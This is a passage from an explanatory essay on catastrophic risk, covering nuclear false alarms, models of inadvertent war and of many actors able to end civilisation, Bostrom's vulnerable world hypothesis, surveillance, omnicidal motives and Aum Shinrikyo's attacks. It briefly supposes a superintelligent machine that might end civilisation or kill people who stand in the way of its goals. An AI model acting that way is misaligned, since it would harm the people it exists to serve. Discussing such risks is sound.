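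A false alarm came on 3 June 1980, again at night. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980* reports that screens showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200. Bomber crews began to man their aircraft, but the changing numbers made the operators suspicious, and engineers later blamed a faulty computer chip. Three days later the computers produced almost the same data. According to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officials stopped the second alarm before it reached a Threat Assessment Conference, although some bomber crews had already started their engines. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter he considered the situation "very serious".

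The Soviet Union had a similar problem on 26 September 1983, a few weeks after one of its fighters shot down a Korean airliner and a few weeks before the NATO exercise Able Archer 83. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow when his computer showed one American missile launch and then four more. He judged it a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he thought the United States would begin a war with a huge barrage, and he did not trust the new satellites. Ground radar showed no missiles. Investigators found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches, according to Russia Matters.

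Some specialists in the Soviet forces doubt the popular claim that Petrov saved the world, because other officers would have compared the satellite data with radar, and the decision to launch was not his. Barrett and colleagues treat the incident as roughly equivalent to a Threat Assessment Conference that went no further. Petrov's judgement was good, but nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported the alarm as a real attack.

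In January 1995 a false warning of attack reached Russia's president. Scientists had launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who saw something that looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine. The next day President Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket flew away from Russia and fell into the sea. This is the only case known to Barrett and colleagues in which early warning of an attack led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. Other analysts think accounts of the incident exaggerate the danger, because relations with Washington were good, a lone rocket would have been an unlikely way to start a war, and Yeltsin may have been showing off the briefcase.

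On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the crew apparently never got the message. The submarine was stiflingly hot, its batteries were low and it had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be on board, helped to calm Savitsky, and B-59 surfaced.

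Historians disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing. Another Soviet submarine commander doubted that Savitsky had given the order. Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired their guns. If Savitsky had fired, the attack would have been inadvertent and probably unauthorised.

Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted that to happen, though both had accepted a crisis in which it could. Schelling thought governments sometimes take such risks on purpose. He called this "a threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who would never choose a nuclear war can still raise the risk of one, hoping the other side will give way before somebody makes a mistake.

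### Did the safeguards work?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the safety of American nuclear forces using the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident". Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where the parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw and events move so quickly that people have little time to step in. Sagan found that nuclear command systems had both properties. He also argued that adding safety devices could make a system less safe, since each new device adds another part that can interact with the rest.

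One of his examples comes from the Cuban crisis. Late on 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice drills during the crisis, so they believed that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

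People with more confidence in the system can answer that somebody did stop the fighters. In 1979 and 1980 other sensors contradicted the computers, and in 1983 a trained officer noticed that the reported attack made no sense. Organisations can also learn, as NORAD did after the 1979 alarm, when it made sure that nobody could run a training tape on the main system again. On this view, hundreds of false alarms without a mistaken launch suggest that the safeguards are good.

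NORAD's repair partly supports this view. It prevented a repeat of the same mistake, but seven months later a faulty chip caused a similar alarm. The false alarms from 1979 to 1995 are also weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform in a crisis, because most occurred when nobody expected a war.

NORAD's rules also changed when tension rose. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, as saying that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Any two of the three were enough for high confidence. In a crisis, intelligence would already suggest an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to reach that level. Even the unexplained failure of a sensor could count as evidence, because saboteurs might have caused it. This is an example of Schelling's seagull problem.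 Requiring two independent sensors was the best protection against false alarms, and NORAD would have relaxed that requirement when a mistake was most likely to lead to war.

### Estimating the chance of an inadvertent war

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported that the United States does not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues had already tried to build one for such a war between the United States and Russia.

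The model starts with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power station might fail. The disaster goes at the top, and below it are the combinations of events that could produce it. For an inadvertent war, a false alarm has to occur, officers have to pass it to the country's leader, and the leader has to order a launch. The model assumes that false alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate. Multiplying that rate by the chances of the later steps gives the rate of inadvertent war. If one serious false alarm occurred each year, one in fifty reached a leader, and leaders launched in response to one in ten of those, an inadvertent war would happen about once in 500 years.

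The real model is more complicated, because it separates crises from calm periods and includes nuclear terrorism that one country might mistake for an attack by the other. The researchers based the rate of ordinary false alarms on American figures from 1977 to 1983. They took a 2 per cent annual chance of a crisis as most likely, which corresponds to one Cuban missile crisis in fifty years, and let that chance vary between zero and 6 per cent. Each crisis lasted between 13 and 30 days. Almost every input was uncertain, so they ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values.

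Under Barrett and colleagues' main assumptions, the average estimate was a 2 per cent chance of inadvertent war each year, with a median of 0.9 per cent and 90 per cent of estimates between 0.02 and 7 per cent. When they assumed instead that no leader would ever believe a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 per cent. The low end of that range would mean one such war every 100,000 years on average, and the high end one every twenty. The absence of a war does little to narrow the range, because by the researchers' test, 37 years without one would count strongly only against estimates above about 8 per cent.

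The weakest part of the model is its estimate of the chance that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm. No leader has ever done so, and Yeltsin's is the only known case in which one considered it. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases in which nobody launched. This method gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader would launch after one such case, and would give one in twelve after ten. With so little evidence, the result depends mostly on the starting assumption. One in three seems very high for a leader who gets an unexpected warning when tensions are low.

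The researchers acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high and that leaving out many other possible failures may make the total too low. They also had to assume that Russian systems behave much like American ones and, because NORAD has stopped publishing the figures, that false alarms are still about as common as in the early 1980s. They recommend paying more attention to ranges and trends than to any single number.

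The model is more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk. Terrorism added little to the total, because ordinary false alarms were much more common, but the time leaders had to decide made a large difference. They would have longer to find out that an alarm was false if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each could be confident that the other was doing so. In the model, this cut the median risk from 0.9 per cent a year to 0.3 per cent. The median fell to 0.5 per cent instead if both countries took their missiles off alert half the time without letting the other know when. This second measure would depend on secrecy, because a country that learned to detect when the other's missiles were off alert might see a chance to strike first and suffer little in return.

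## How does the danger change as more actors gain the capability?

Barrett and colleagues estimated the danger from two countries with closely guarded arsenals. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, John Sotos asks what would happen if thousands or even millions of people could each end civilisation, which he thinks biotechnology may make possible. His model has only two inputs: the number of people with that capability, and the chance that any one of them ends civilisation in a given year.

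### Sotos's model

Call the number of holders E and each holder's annual chance of ending civilisation P. The chance that one holder gets through a year without ending it is 1 − P. If the holders act independently, the chance that all of them do is (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times. Over y years:

Chance of survival = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is the number of years it takes for this chance to fall to one half. Setting the formula equal to one half and taking logarithms gives y = ln 0.5 ÷ (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P, so:

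Median survival ≈ 0.693 ÷ (E × P)

The product E × P is roughly the annual hazard, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before.

| Holders (E) | Annual chance for each (P) | Annual hazard | Median survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 347 years |
| 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 693 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 693 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 693 years |
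| 180,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 6 | 3.8 years |

A million people with a one in a billion chance each are as dangerous as two people with a one in 2,000 chance each. To keep the danger constant as the number of holders grew from two to a million, a society would have to make each holder 500,000 times safer. A median survival time of 693 years still carries a 1 per cent chance that civilisation ends within ten years.

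Nobody knows how many people could design a pathogen that would end civilisation, so Sotos used scientific authorship as a proxy. He searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and found about 180,000 people who had written five or more articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he combined this number with a P of one in a million to get the median of 3.8 years in the table. A P ten times smaller would give a median of nearly 40 years, and one a hundred times smaller would give nearly 400. His original paper forecast decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about how people behave.

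Someone can write five papers on genetic techniques without knowing how to make a dangerous virus, let alone one that could end civilisation. Sotos says that only people who know how to collapse civilisation should count towards E, so 180,000 could be far too many. P is a guess, because he has no record of such people and what they did. He thinks one in a million is probably too low.

Sotos offers the model as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity has seen no sign of other civilisations in a large galaxy. If every civilisation faced the same constant hazard, the number still surviving would halve over each median survival time, and after 80 halvings only one in a trillion trillion would be left.

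The mathematician Joshua Cooper had already proposed a similar answer in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argues that any species able to build rockets will almost immediately use the same computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then use that knowledge to design a pathogen that kills everyone. In Sotos's terms, E grows so large so soon after spaceflight that even a tiny P is enough to cause extinction.

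Cooper concludes that bioterrorism ends every civilisation, but this explains the Fermi paradox only if it is very nearly true. If one civilisation in a thousand restricted dangerous biology to a few people, it might survive and spread visibly across the galaxy. The galaxy could also look empty because life rarely begins, so the lack of visible civilisations is little evidence about bioterrorism.

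### What one more holder adds

Sotos calculates that with 3,000 holders, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, civilisation's median survival time is 231 years, and one more holder shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 holders, the median is 23 years, and one more shortens it by less than seven hours. He concludes that a superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people at almost everything, would add little risk in a world where many people could already end civilisation.

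Measuring the danger by the loss of median lifespan makes later holders look safer than they are. The 30,001st holder adds one in a million to the annual hazard, just as the 3,001st did. The loss in years is smaller only because civilisation has fewer years left to lose. A government deciding whether to let one more laboratory work with a dangerous technique should therefore look at the increase in hazard.

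Sotos's conclusion also depends on how dangerous the new holder is. He considers a superintelligence with a 5 per cent annual chance of ending civilisation, which is as dangerous as 50,000 of his biologists. If it joined 3,000 biologists, the median would fall from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that 50,000 people gaining the capability is more likely than the emergence of software with the goal of killing everyone, and would probably happen sooner. This is a forecast about biology and computing that his arithmetic does not test.

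### When rare motives begin to matter

P includes both deliberate and accidental catastrophes. Suppose one holder in a million wants mass destruction and has a 50% chance of carrying it out in any given year. Averaged over all holders, deliberate use adds one in two million to P. If each holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by accident is higher than that, accidents make up most of the hazard. Adding more holders of the same kind does not change this, because it increases both risks in the same proportion.

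The share of the danger that comes from deliberate use can change when a different kind of actor gains the capability. Suppose the leader of a nuclear state and someone working alone on a pathogen each have a one in two million chance per year of deliberately causing a catastrophe. The leader also has to deal with false alarms and frightened enemies, and might have a one in 1,000 chance per year of starting a war by mistake, which is 2,000 times the chance of starting one deliberately. The person working alone has no warning system to misread and no enemy about to strike first. A catastrophic leak is still possible, but if its chance were below one in two million per year, motives would account for most of the danger.

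The number of holders also affects the chance that at least one of them wants mass destruction, which the averages don't show. A small group, such as the nine nuclear leaders, probably contains no such person. If one person in a million wants mass destruction, the chance is about 10 per cent for 100,000 holders, 63 per cent for a million and close to 100 per cent for ten million.

If one holder in a million has destructive motives, an assessor who ignores such motives will usually be right while the number of holders is well below a million, and almost certainly wrong once it is well above. If the rate were one in 10,000, the change would come at around 10,000 holders. There is little evidence of how common such motives are.

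### Easy nukes

Bostrom illustrates the situation after that change with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb based on it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough.

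Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If he had convinced President Roosevelt, the government might have closed every university physics department, but the students sent home would have speculated about the reason until some of them worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery anyway. A ban on glass, metal and batteries would have had no chance, at least until several cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, and the police execute on the spot anyone they find with forbidden materials.

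Bostrom uses the story to introduce the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly today's, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something highly illegal, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Most people care a good deal about money, status and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

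A Type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely in this condition. Greater destructiveness can make up for greater difficulty of use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen in that year that would kill billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

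Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom thinks that halving the apocalyptic residual, the small number of people from whom the danger comes, would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, so devastating civilisation might take one attacker, or ten, or several thousand. Suppose the number needed is between one and 10,000, with each of the four powers of ten in that range equally likely. Halving the residual reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is about 7.5 per cent of the range.

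In Sotos's model, by contrast, halving P doubles the median survival time. The two results are compatible because Sotos calculates how long civilisation lasts, while Bostrom is concerned with whether it survives at all. If the median is 693 years, doubling it gives civilisation about seven more centuries to find a defence. But if ten people could each end civilisation alone, and each had an even chance of doing so in any year, the median would be about five weeks, and removing five of those people would extend it to about ten weeks.

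Persuasion and screening are more useful when few people have the capability. Bostrom expects some dangerous techniques to require special equipment and training at first, so only the staff of a certain type of laboratory could use them. Screening applicants for those jobs could noticeably reduce the risk for the first few years.

### Good intentions, separate judgements

Screening out malicious people would not protect against someone who means well but is wrong. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who care only about the common good, each of whom could do something that would affect everyone. They show that if each person acts on their own judgement, somebody will go ahead more often than is best for everyone.

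Suppose that publishing the recipe for a certain virus would be a disaster, and that each scientist who knows it has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be safe. If one scientist knows the recipe, the chance of publication is 5 per cent. With five it is 23 per cent, with 20 it is 64 per cent and with a hundred it is over 99 per cent. These figures come from Sotos's formula, with the chance of a misjudgement in place of P. The scientists who judge correctly cannot prevent publication, because any one who misjudges the danger can publish alone.

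*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder has often paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives examples of the unilateralist's curse, including the introduction of rabbits to Australia, leaks about weapons technology, and the possibility of one country trying to cool the climate by itself. In Bostrom's story about Szilard, someone who thinks the ban on physics is pointless might publish the secret to prove it.

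Under the proposed remedy, a principle of conformity, people would give more weight to what others in the same position think. They might discuss the matter first, take a vote, or hold back if most of the others are holding back. This works partly by making their errors less independent. If 20 scientists shared their data and reached one joint decision that had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of a disaster would be 5 per cent instead of 64.

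Conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that people who act without permission have done a great deal of good, and notes that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history does not clearly support their principle. A strict rule would also produce the opposite error. If all 20 scientists had to agree before publishing something useful, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they would suppress it 64 per cent of the time.

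The objection is persuasive for ordinary science, where a society can usually recover from a mistaken publication and learn from it, but much weaker when one mistake could kill a billion people. However many useful discoveries people have published against advice, that record doesn't show that the next such publication is safe unless those discoveries carried a similar danger.

### Testing the assumptions

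Sotos's formula treats holders as independent, but real people influence one another. Ten scientists who would all make the same mistake because they rely on the same faulty data are no more dangerous than one. Influence can also increase the danger. Bostrom expects that after the first attack with an easy nuclear weapon, everyone would know that such attacks were possible, and more people would consider one. Such imitation matters most when it takes hundreds of attacks to destroy civilisation, since imitators would add nothing if a single release of a pathogen could do it.

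P is the chance that a holder succeeds in ending civilisation, which may be far lower than the chance that he tries. If an attack required ten steps and he had an even chance of completing each one, about one attempt in a thousand would succeed. Failed attempts would also alert the police and give governments time to respond, so the hazard might fall after the first few. Multiplying the number of scientists with relevant skills by the share who are malicious ignores both the chance of failure and the response to earlier attempts.

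The model also does not include defence as a separate factor. Sotos expects defenders to lag behind attackers in biology. A microbe can spread widely before anyone has developed a treatment, and a vaccine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe. Defenders must also prepare for every disease an attacker might choose.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute says he once thought physics alone determined whether a cheap, simple way of causing a catastrophe could exist, given what a civilisation could already build. He now thinks it also depends on circumstances, including accidents of history such as whether people's immune systems can recognise a particular virus. Fire is much less dangerous in a city that has fire engines and building regulations. So the danger could fall even as more actors gained the capability, if defences improved fast enough.

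Bostrom accepts part of this. He wants researchers and governments to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that protection arrives first. He warns that this would not be enough against a technology whose dangers remain much easier to create than to defend against.

How the hazard changes over time can matter more than its starting level. Suppose the annual hazard is one in 1,000 today and the number of holders doubles every ten years while P stays the same. The median survival time is then about 56 years, compared with 693 years if the hazard stayed constant. Any constant hazard above zero would eventually end civilisation, but if the hazard halved every ten years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 1.4 per cent.

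Holders also differ in how likely they are to use the capability. Sotos shows that their yearly chances roughly add up as long as nobody's is above about 10 per cent, so someone with three times the usual chance counts as three holders. In one example, he supposes that the necessary scientists and equipment would cost a billion dollars, which 2,755 people and families had in 2021. If each has a one in a million chance per year, the median survival time is 251 years. If just one of them has a 15 per cent chance, it falls to 4.2 years. An assessor who interviewed 2,000 of these people and found them all harmless could still miss nearly all of the danger, because one person outside that group could account for it.

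Sotos also held that spreading P around its average shortens survival. This is correct if the holders actually differ and their true average stays the same. If two holders each have a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation in a given year, the chance that it survives the year is 81 per cent. If one holder has no chance of ending it and the other has a 20 per cent chance, the chance of survival falls to 80 per cent. When the chances are as small as one in a million, the difference is too small to matter.

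Uncertainty about P has the opposite effect if all the holders share the same unknown P, because it raises the average chance of survival. Take a period long enough that E × P × y equals 1, which gives civilisation a 37 per cent chance of survival. Suppose instead that P is equally likely to be zero or twice its original value. Survival is then certain in the first case and has a 14 per cent chance in the second, for an average of 57 per cent. A forecast that uses a single best guess for P can therefore be too pessimistic, even if that guess equals the average of the possible values.

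Survival would also be evidence about P in this case. Someone who began with even odds that P is zero, and then saw civilisation survive the whole period, should now put the chance at 88 per cent. In Sotos's formula, P is a known value, so the hazard is the same after a thousand quiet years as after one.

### Is the world vulnerable?

Robin Hanson, an economist, doubts that technology is giving small groups far more destructive power, a possibility that Sotos, Cooper and Bostrom all take seriously. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) says he has yet to see a data series in which the damage done by individuals or small groups keeps rising, whether they use guns, bombs, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, one of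 Bostrom's co-authors on the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg compared how deadly historical weapons were per dollar, found the AK-47 rifle roughly equal to nuclear weapons, and saw no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

This is good evidence against a steady increase so far. An arsonist in a crowded theatre could kill hundreds of people two centuries ago, and few lone attackers since then have killed more. But Bostrom is worried about a single catastrophic invention rather than a steady trend. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, and a long run of harmless balls would not reveal whether the next one was black. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of the damage done by single bombs up to 1944. Cost is also an imperfect guide because, as a reader of Hanson's post remarked, a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build.

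Nielsen makes a related point with the story of Admiral William Leahy, who told President Truman, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy knew a great deal about weapons, but nothing in his experience resembled nuclear fission. Nielsen also argues that a simple way to cause a catastrophe could exist without having been found by accident, because chance has tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a scientist who understands the subject can narrow the search to the promising ones.

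Nielsen proposes a "Friendly World Hypothesis" as a rough opposite to Bostrom's. Under this hypothesis, technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as limited as they are now. He thinks most people who work on advanced technology assume this without argument, as he did for most of his life. He now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously enough to doubt whether scientists should pursue all basic research openly and aggressively forever. Both hypotheses are hard to test because they are about technologies that nobody has invented yet.

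### The danger of watching everyone

Bostrom's general remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is policing good enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. As an illustration, he imagines a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear around the neck. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

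A system for stopping people who want to end civilisation would have to work almost perfectly. If 8,000 of the world's eight billion people wanted to do so and the system stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight would remain. That might be tolerable if they had bombs that could each destroy a city, but the system might be useless against a pathogen that needs only one release. False alarms would also be a problem. If the system wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand each year, it would accuse about eight million innocent people, a thousand for every person who wanted to end civilisation.

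A more serious objection is that the people who ran a universal surveillance system would have enormous power. Sotos observes that Stalin could kill a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and could not have done it in Switzerland. Universal surveillance would give a future Stalin a far better apparatus and make it much harder for anyone to organise against him. It might reduce the number of people who could end civilisation while making a few rulers more dangerous. It would also do little about nuclear war, since the states that ran the surveillance would still have their missiles.

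Bostrom acknowledges that his remedies have serious potential downsides but says almost nothing about them because he thinks they are already well known. Hanson objects that someone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should also look for new dangers. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law" and worries that policies designed for extreme and unlikely events will turn out badly. The risk of catastrophe calls for more government and the risk of tyranny calls for less, but both outcomes are unlikely, which makes them hard to weigh against each other.

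Nielsen thinks the record of the Stasi and the KGB justifies extreme reluctance about surveillance, but he does not rule it out. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical East German. He asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave ordinary freedoms alone. He does not yet have a design, but he thinks there is plenty of room for improvement because most existing systems have little outside oversight and face no real competition.

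Bostrom also suggests narrower measures that would keep E small without monitoring everyone. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a machine for it, and governments could run background checks on the staff of some laboratories. If such rules cut the number of holders from 180,000 to 1,800, Sotos's formula would give a median of 385 years instead of 3.8. The rules would work only while the dangerous step needed something scarce, unlike in the easy nukes story, where the ingredients are in every house.

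## How many people would want to use such a capability, and could they obtain it?

No one has a reliable count of the people who would destroy humanity if they could. Researchers know more about the motives such people might have and about the few groups that have tried to kill on a very large scale.

### Who would press the button?

Torres imagines a world full of "doomsday buttons" that anybody could reach, and asks who would press one. Pressing a button involves no practical difficulty, so the answer depends only on motive.

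Anyone who wants human extinction has to accept their own death and want everybody else's. This rules out most of the enemies governments worry about. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, points out that the Irish Republican Army could not have won Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Suicide bombers usually die for a group they want to survive.

Torres is left with five kinds of agent: individuals with a private grievance, radical environmentalists, religious terrorists (especially those who expect an imminent apocalypse), rogue states, and superintelligent machines. A state would be unlikely to want extinction, but Torres fears that one could impose a permanent world tyranny. A machine might kill people simply because they were in the way of some other goal.

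The human examples had different aims. James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in 2010 and demanded that people stop having children. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial civilisation rather than the species. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder with a grudge over a planning dispute, armoured a bulldozer in 2004 and knocked down several buildings in his town. Some residents said he took care not to hurt anyone, and he was the only person who died.

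A few people reach the same conclusion through philosophy. Negative utilitarians hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering, and R. N. Smart observed in 1958 that this seems to imply we should blow up the world. Hardly anyone outside universities holds the view, but FJehn connects the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs with "efilism", a related belief that people should not have children. The bomber used conventional explosives and killed only himself.

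Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later sorted such people by their aims, which are largely separate from their motives. They may want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off a worldwide or apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. James Ellison, who led an American far-right militia, thought Christ would return only after a race war, so he belongs with those who want a war. An environmentalist could have any of the four aims.

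The later typology shows that the button test misses some of the people an assessor should worry about. A man who wanted to kill two billion people and live among the rest would not press the button, because it would kill him and everyone he hoped to save. He would still be trying to cause a catastrophe well above Bostrom's threshold.

Torres found no notable group that wanted both to kill everyone and to die. The 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult who killed themselves in 1997 attacked no one else, and most apocalyptic sects expect their members to be saved.

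### What can stand in for a count?

Mass shooters are one possible proxy for people who would want to use such a capability, because many of them are ready to die. The Violence Project, an American research group, recorded 172 people who carried out public mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, and classed nearly 70 per cent of them as suicidal before or during the attack. The total is about one shooter for every two million people living in the country in 2019. The same rate among eight billion people would give about 4,000 shooters over a similar period.

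Far fewer than 4,000 people may want to end humanity. Eric Harris, one of the Columbine killers, wrote in his diary that he wanted to kill mankind, but many gunmen attack a particular school or workplace because of a grievance against it. The true number could also be higher than 4,000. A shooting takes planning and nerve, so some people who would never face a victim might still, in a low moment, press a button that would end humanity.

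Airline pilots come closer to the thought experiment, since each of them can kill everyone on board with a few movements. French investigators concluded that Andreas Lubitz, a Germanwings co-pilot, deliberately flew his aircraft into a mountain in 2015, killing himself and 149 others. Investigators have blamed pilots for a handful of similar crashes since 1990, though some of those findings are disputed. Five such crashes in thirty years, among perhaps 300,000 pilots, would mean one per 1.8 million pilots each year. This is close to Sotos's guess of one in a million, but the match may be a coincidence. Airlines screen their pilots, and a suicidal pilot may hardly be thinking about the passengers, let alone the rest of humanity.

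Surveys of apocalyptic belief produce much larger numbers, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people would want to cause a catastrophe. Nearly all of these believers are waiting for God to act and have no wish to start the apocalypse themselves. Torres cites Pew Research Center polls in which 41 per cent of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and 83 per cent of Afghans expected the Mahdi, Islam's messianic figure, in their lifetimes. Torres treats these beliefs as a base from which violent apocalyptic movements could grow, particularly if climate change makes life harder.

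Surveys that ask more directly have not produced a reliable estimate either. In a 2018 paper on the "need for chaos", the political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux reported that about a quarter of respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground. Very few of those people can have meant it literally. Surveys are also poorly suited to measuring anything so rare. If one person in a million would use a catastrophic capability, a poll of 1,000 people has a 0.1 per cent chance of including one of them. The same poll would produce about ten false positives if one respondent in a hundred ticked the box carelessly or as a joke.

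### A lot of people watching

Analysts of terrorism long thought that the groups most able to kill on a large scale did not want to. Brian Jenkins of RAND wrote in a 1975 paper, *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, that terrorists want "a lot of people watching", not a lot of people dead. He saw terrorism as a kind of theatre. A massacre could alienate a group's sympathisers, divide its members and provoke a government into destroying it.

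The record of the time supported him. Terrorists in the 1970s mostly hijacked aircraft, took hostages and planted small bombs, though they could have killed many more people with the weapons they already had. When a group goes years without using such weapons to kill as many people as it could, its restraint gives an assessor evidence of its intent that its manifestos would not. Two later organisations, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan and al-Qaeda, led from Afghanistan, did not show the same restraint.

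### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. The most detailed account of its weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with former leaders, some of them on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a summary by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, puts the cult's membership in Japan at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 by 1995. The cult had about two dozen properties in Japan, offices in three other countries and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

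Asahara's aims changed over several years. In 1985 he was predicting an apocalypse that he and his followers would help avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and eventually that they should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. By then its members had killed a follower who wanted to leave, and a lawyer with his wife and baby son. Each crime made it easier to contemplate the next and harder for anyone involved to get out.

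Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks hurt nobody, as far as anyone can tell. In 1990 members drove around spraying what they believed to be a deadly toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. One man fell into a tank of the material and almost drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. A second campaign in 1993 also failed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* cites a newspaper investigation that found at least nine biological attacks, all of which failed.

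Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attacks killed 20 people in total and made thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Fox News' *Study* reports 13 deaths and more than 6,000 injuries in Tokyo.

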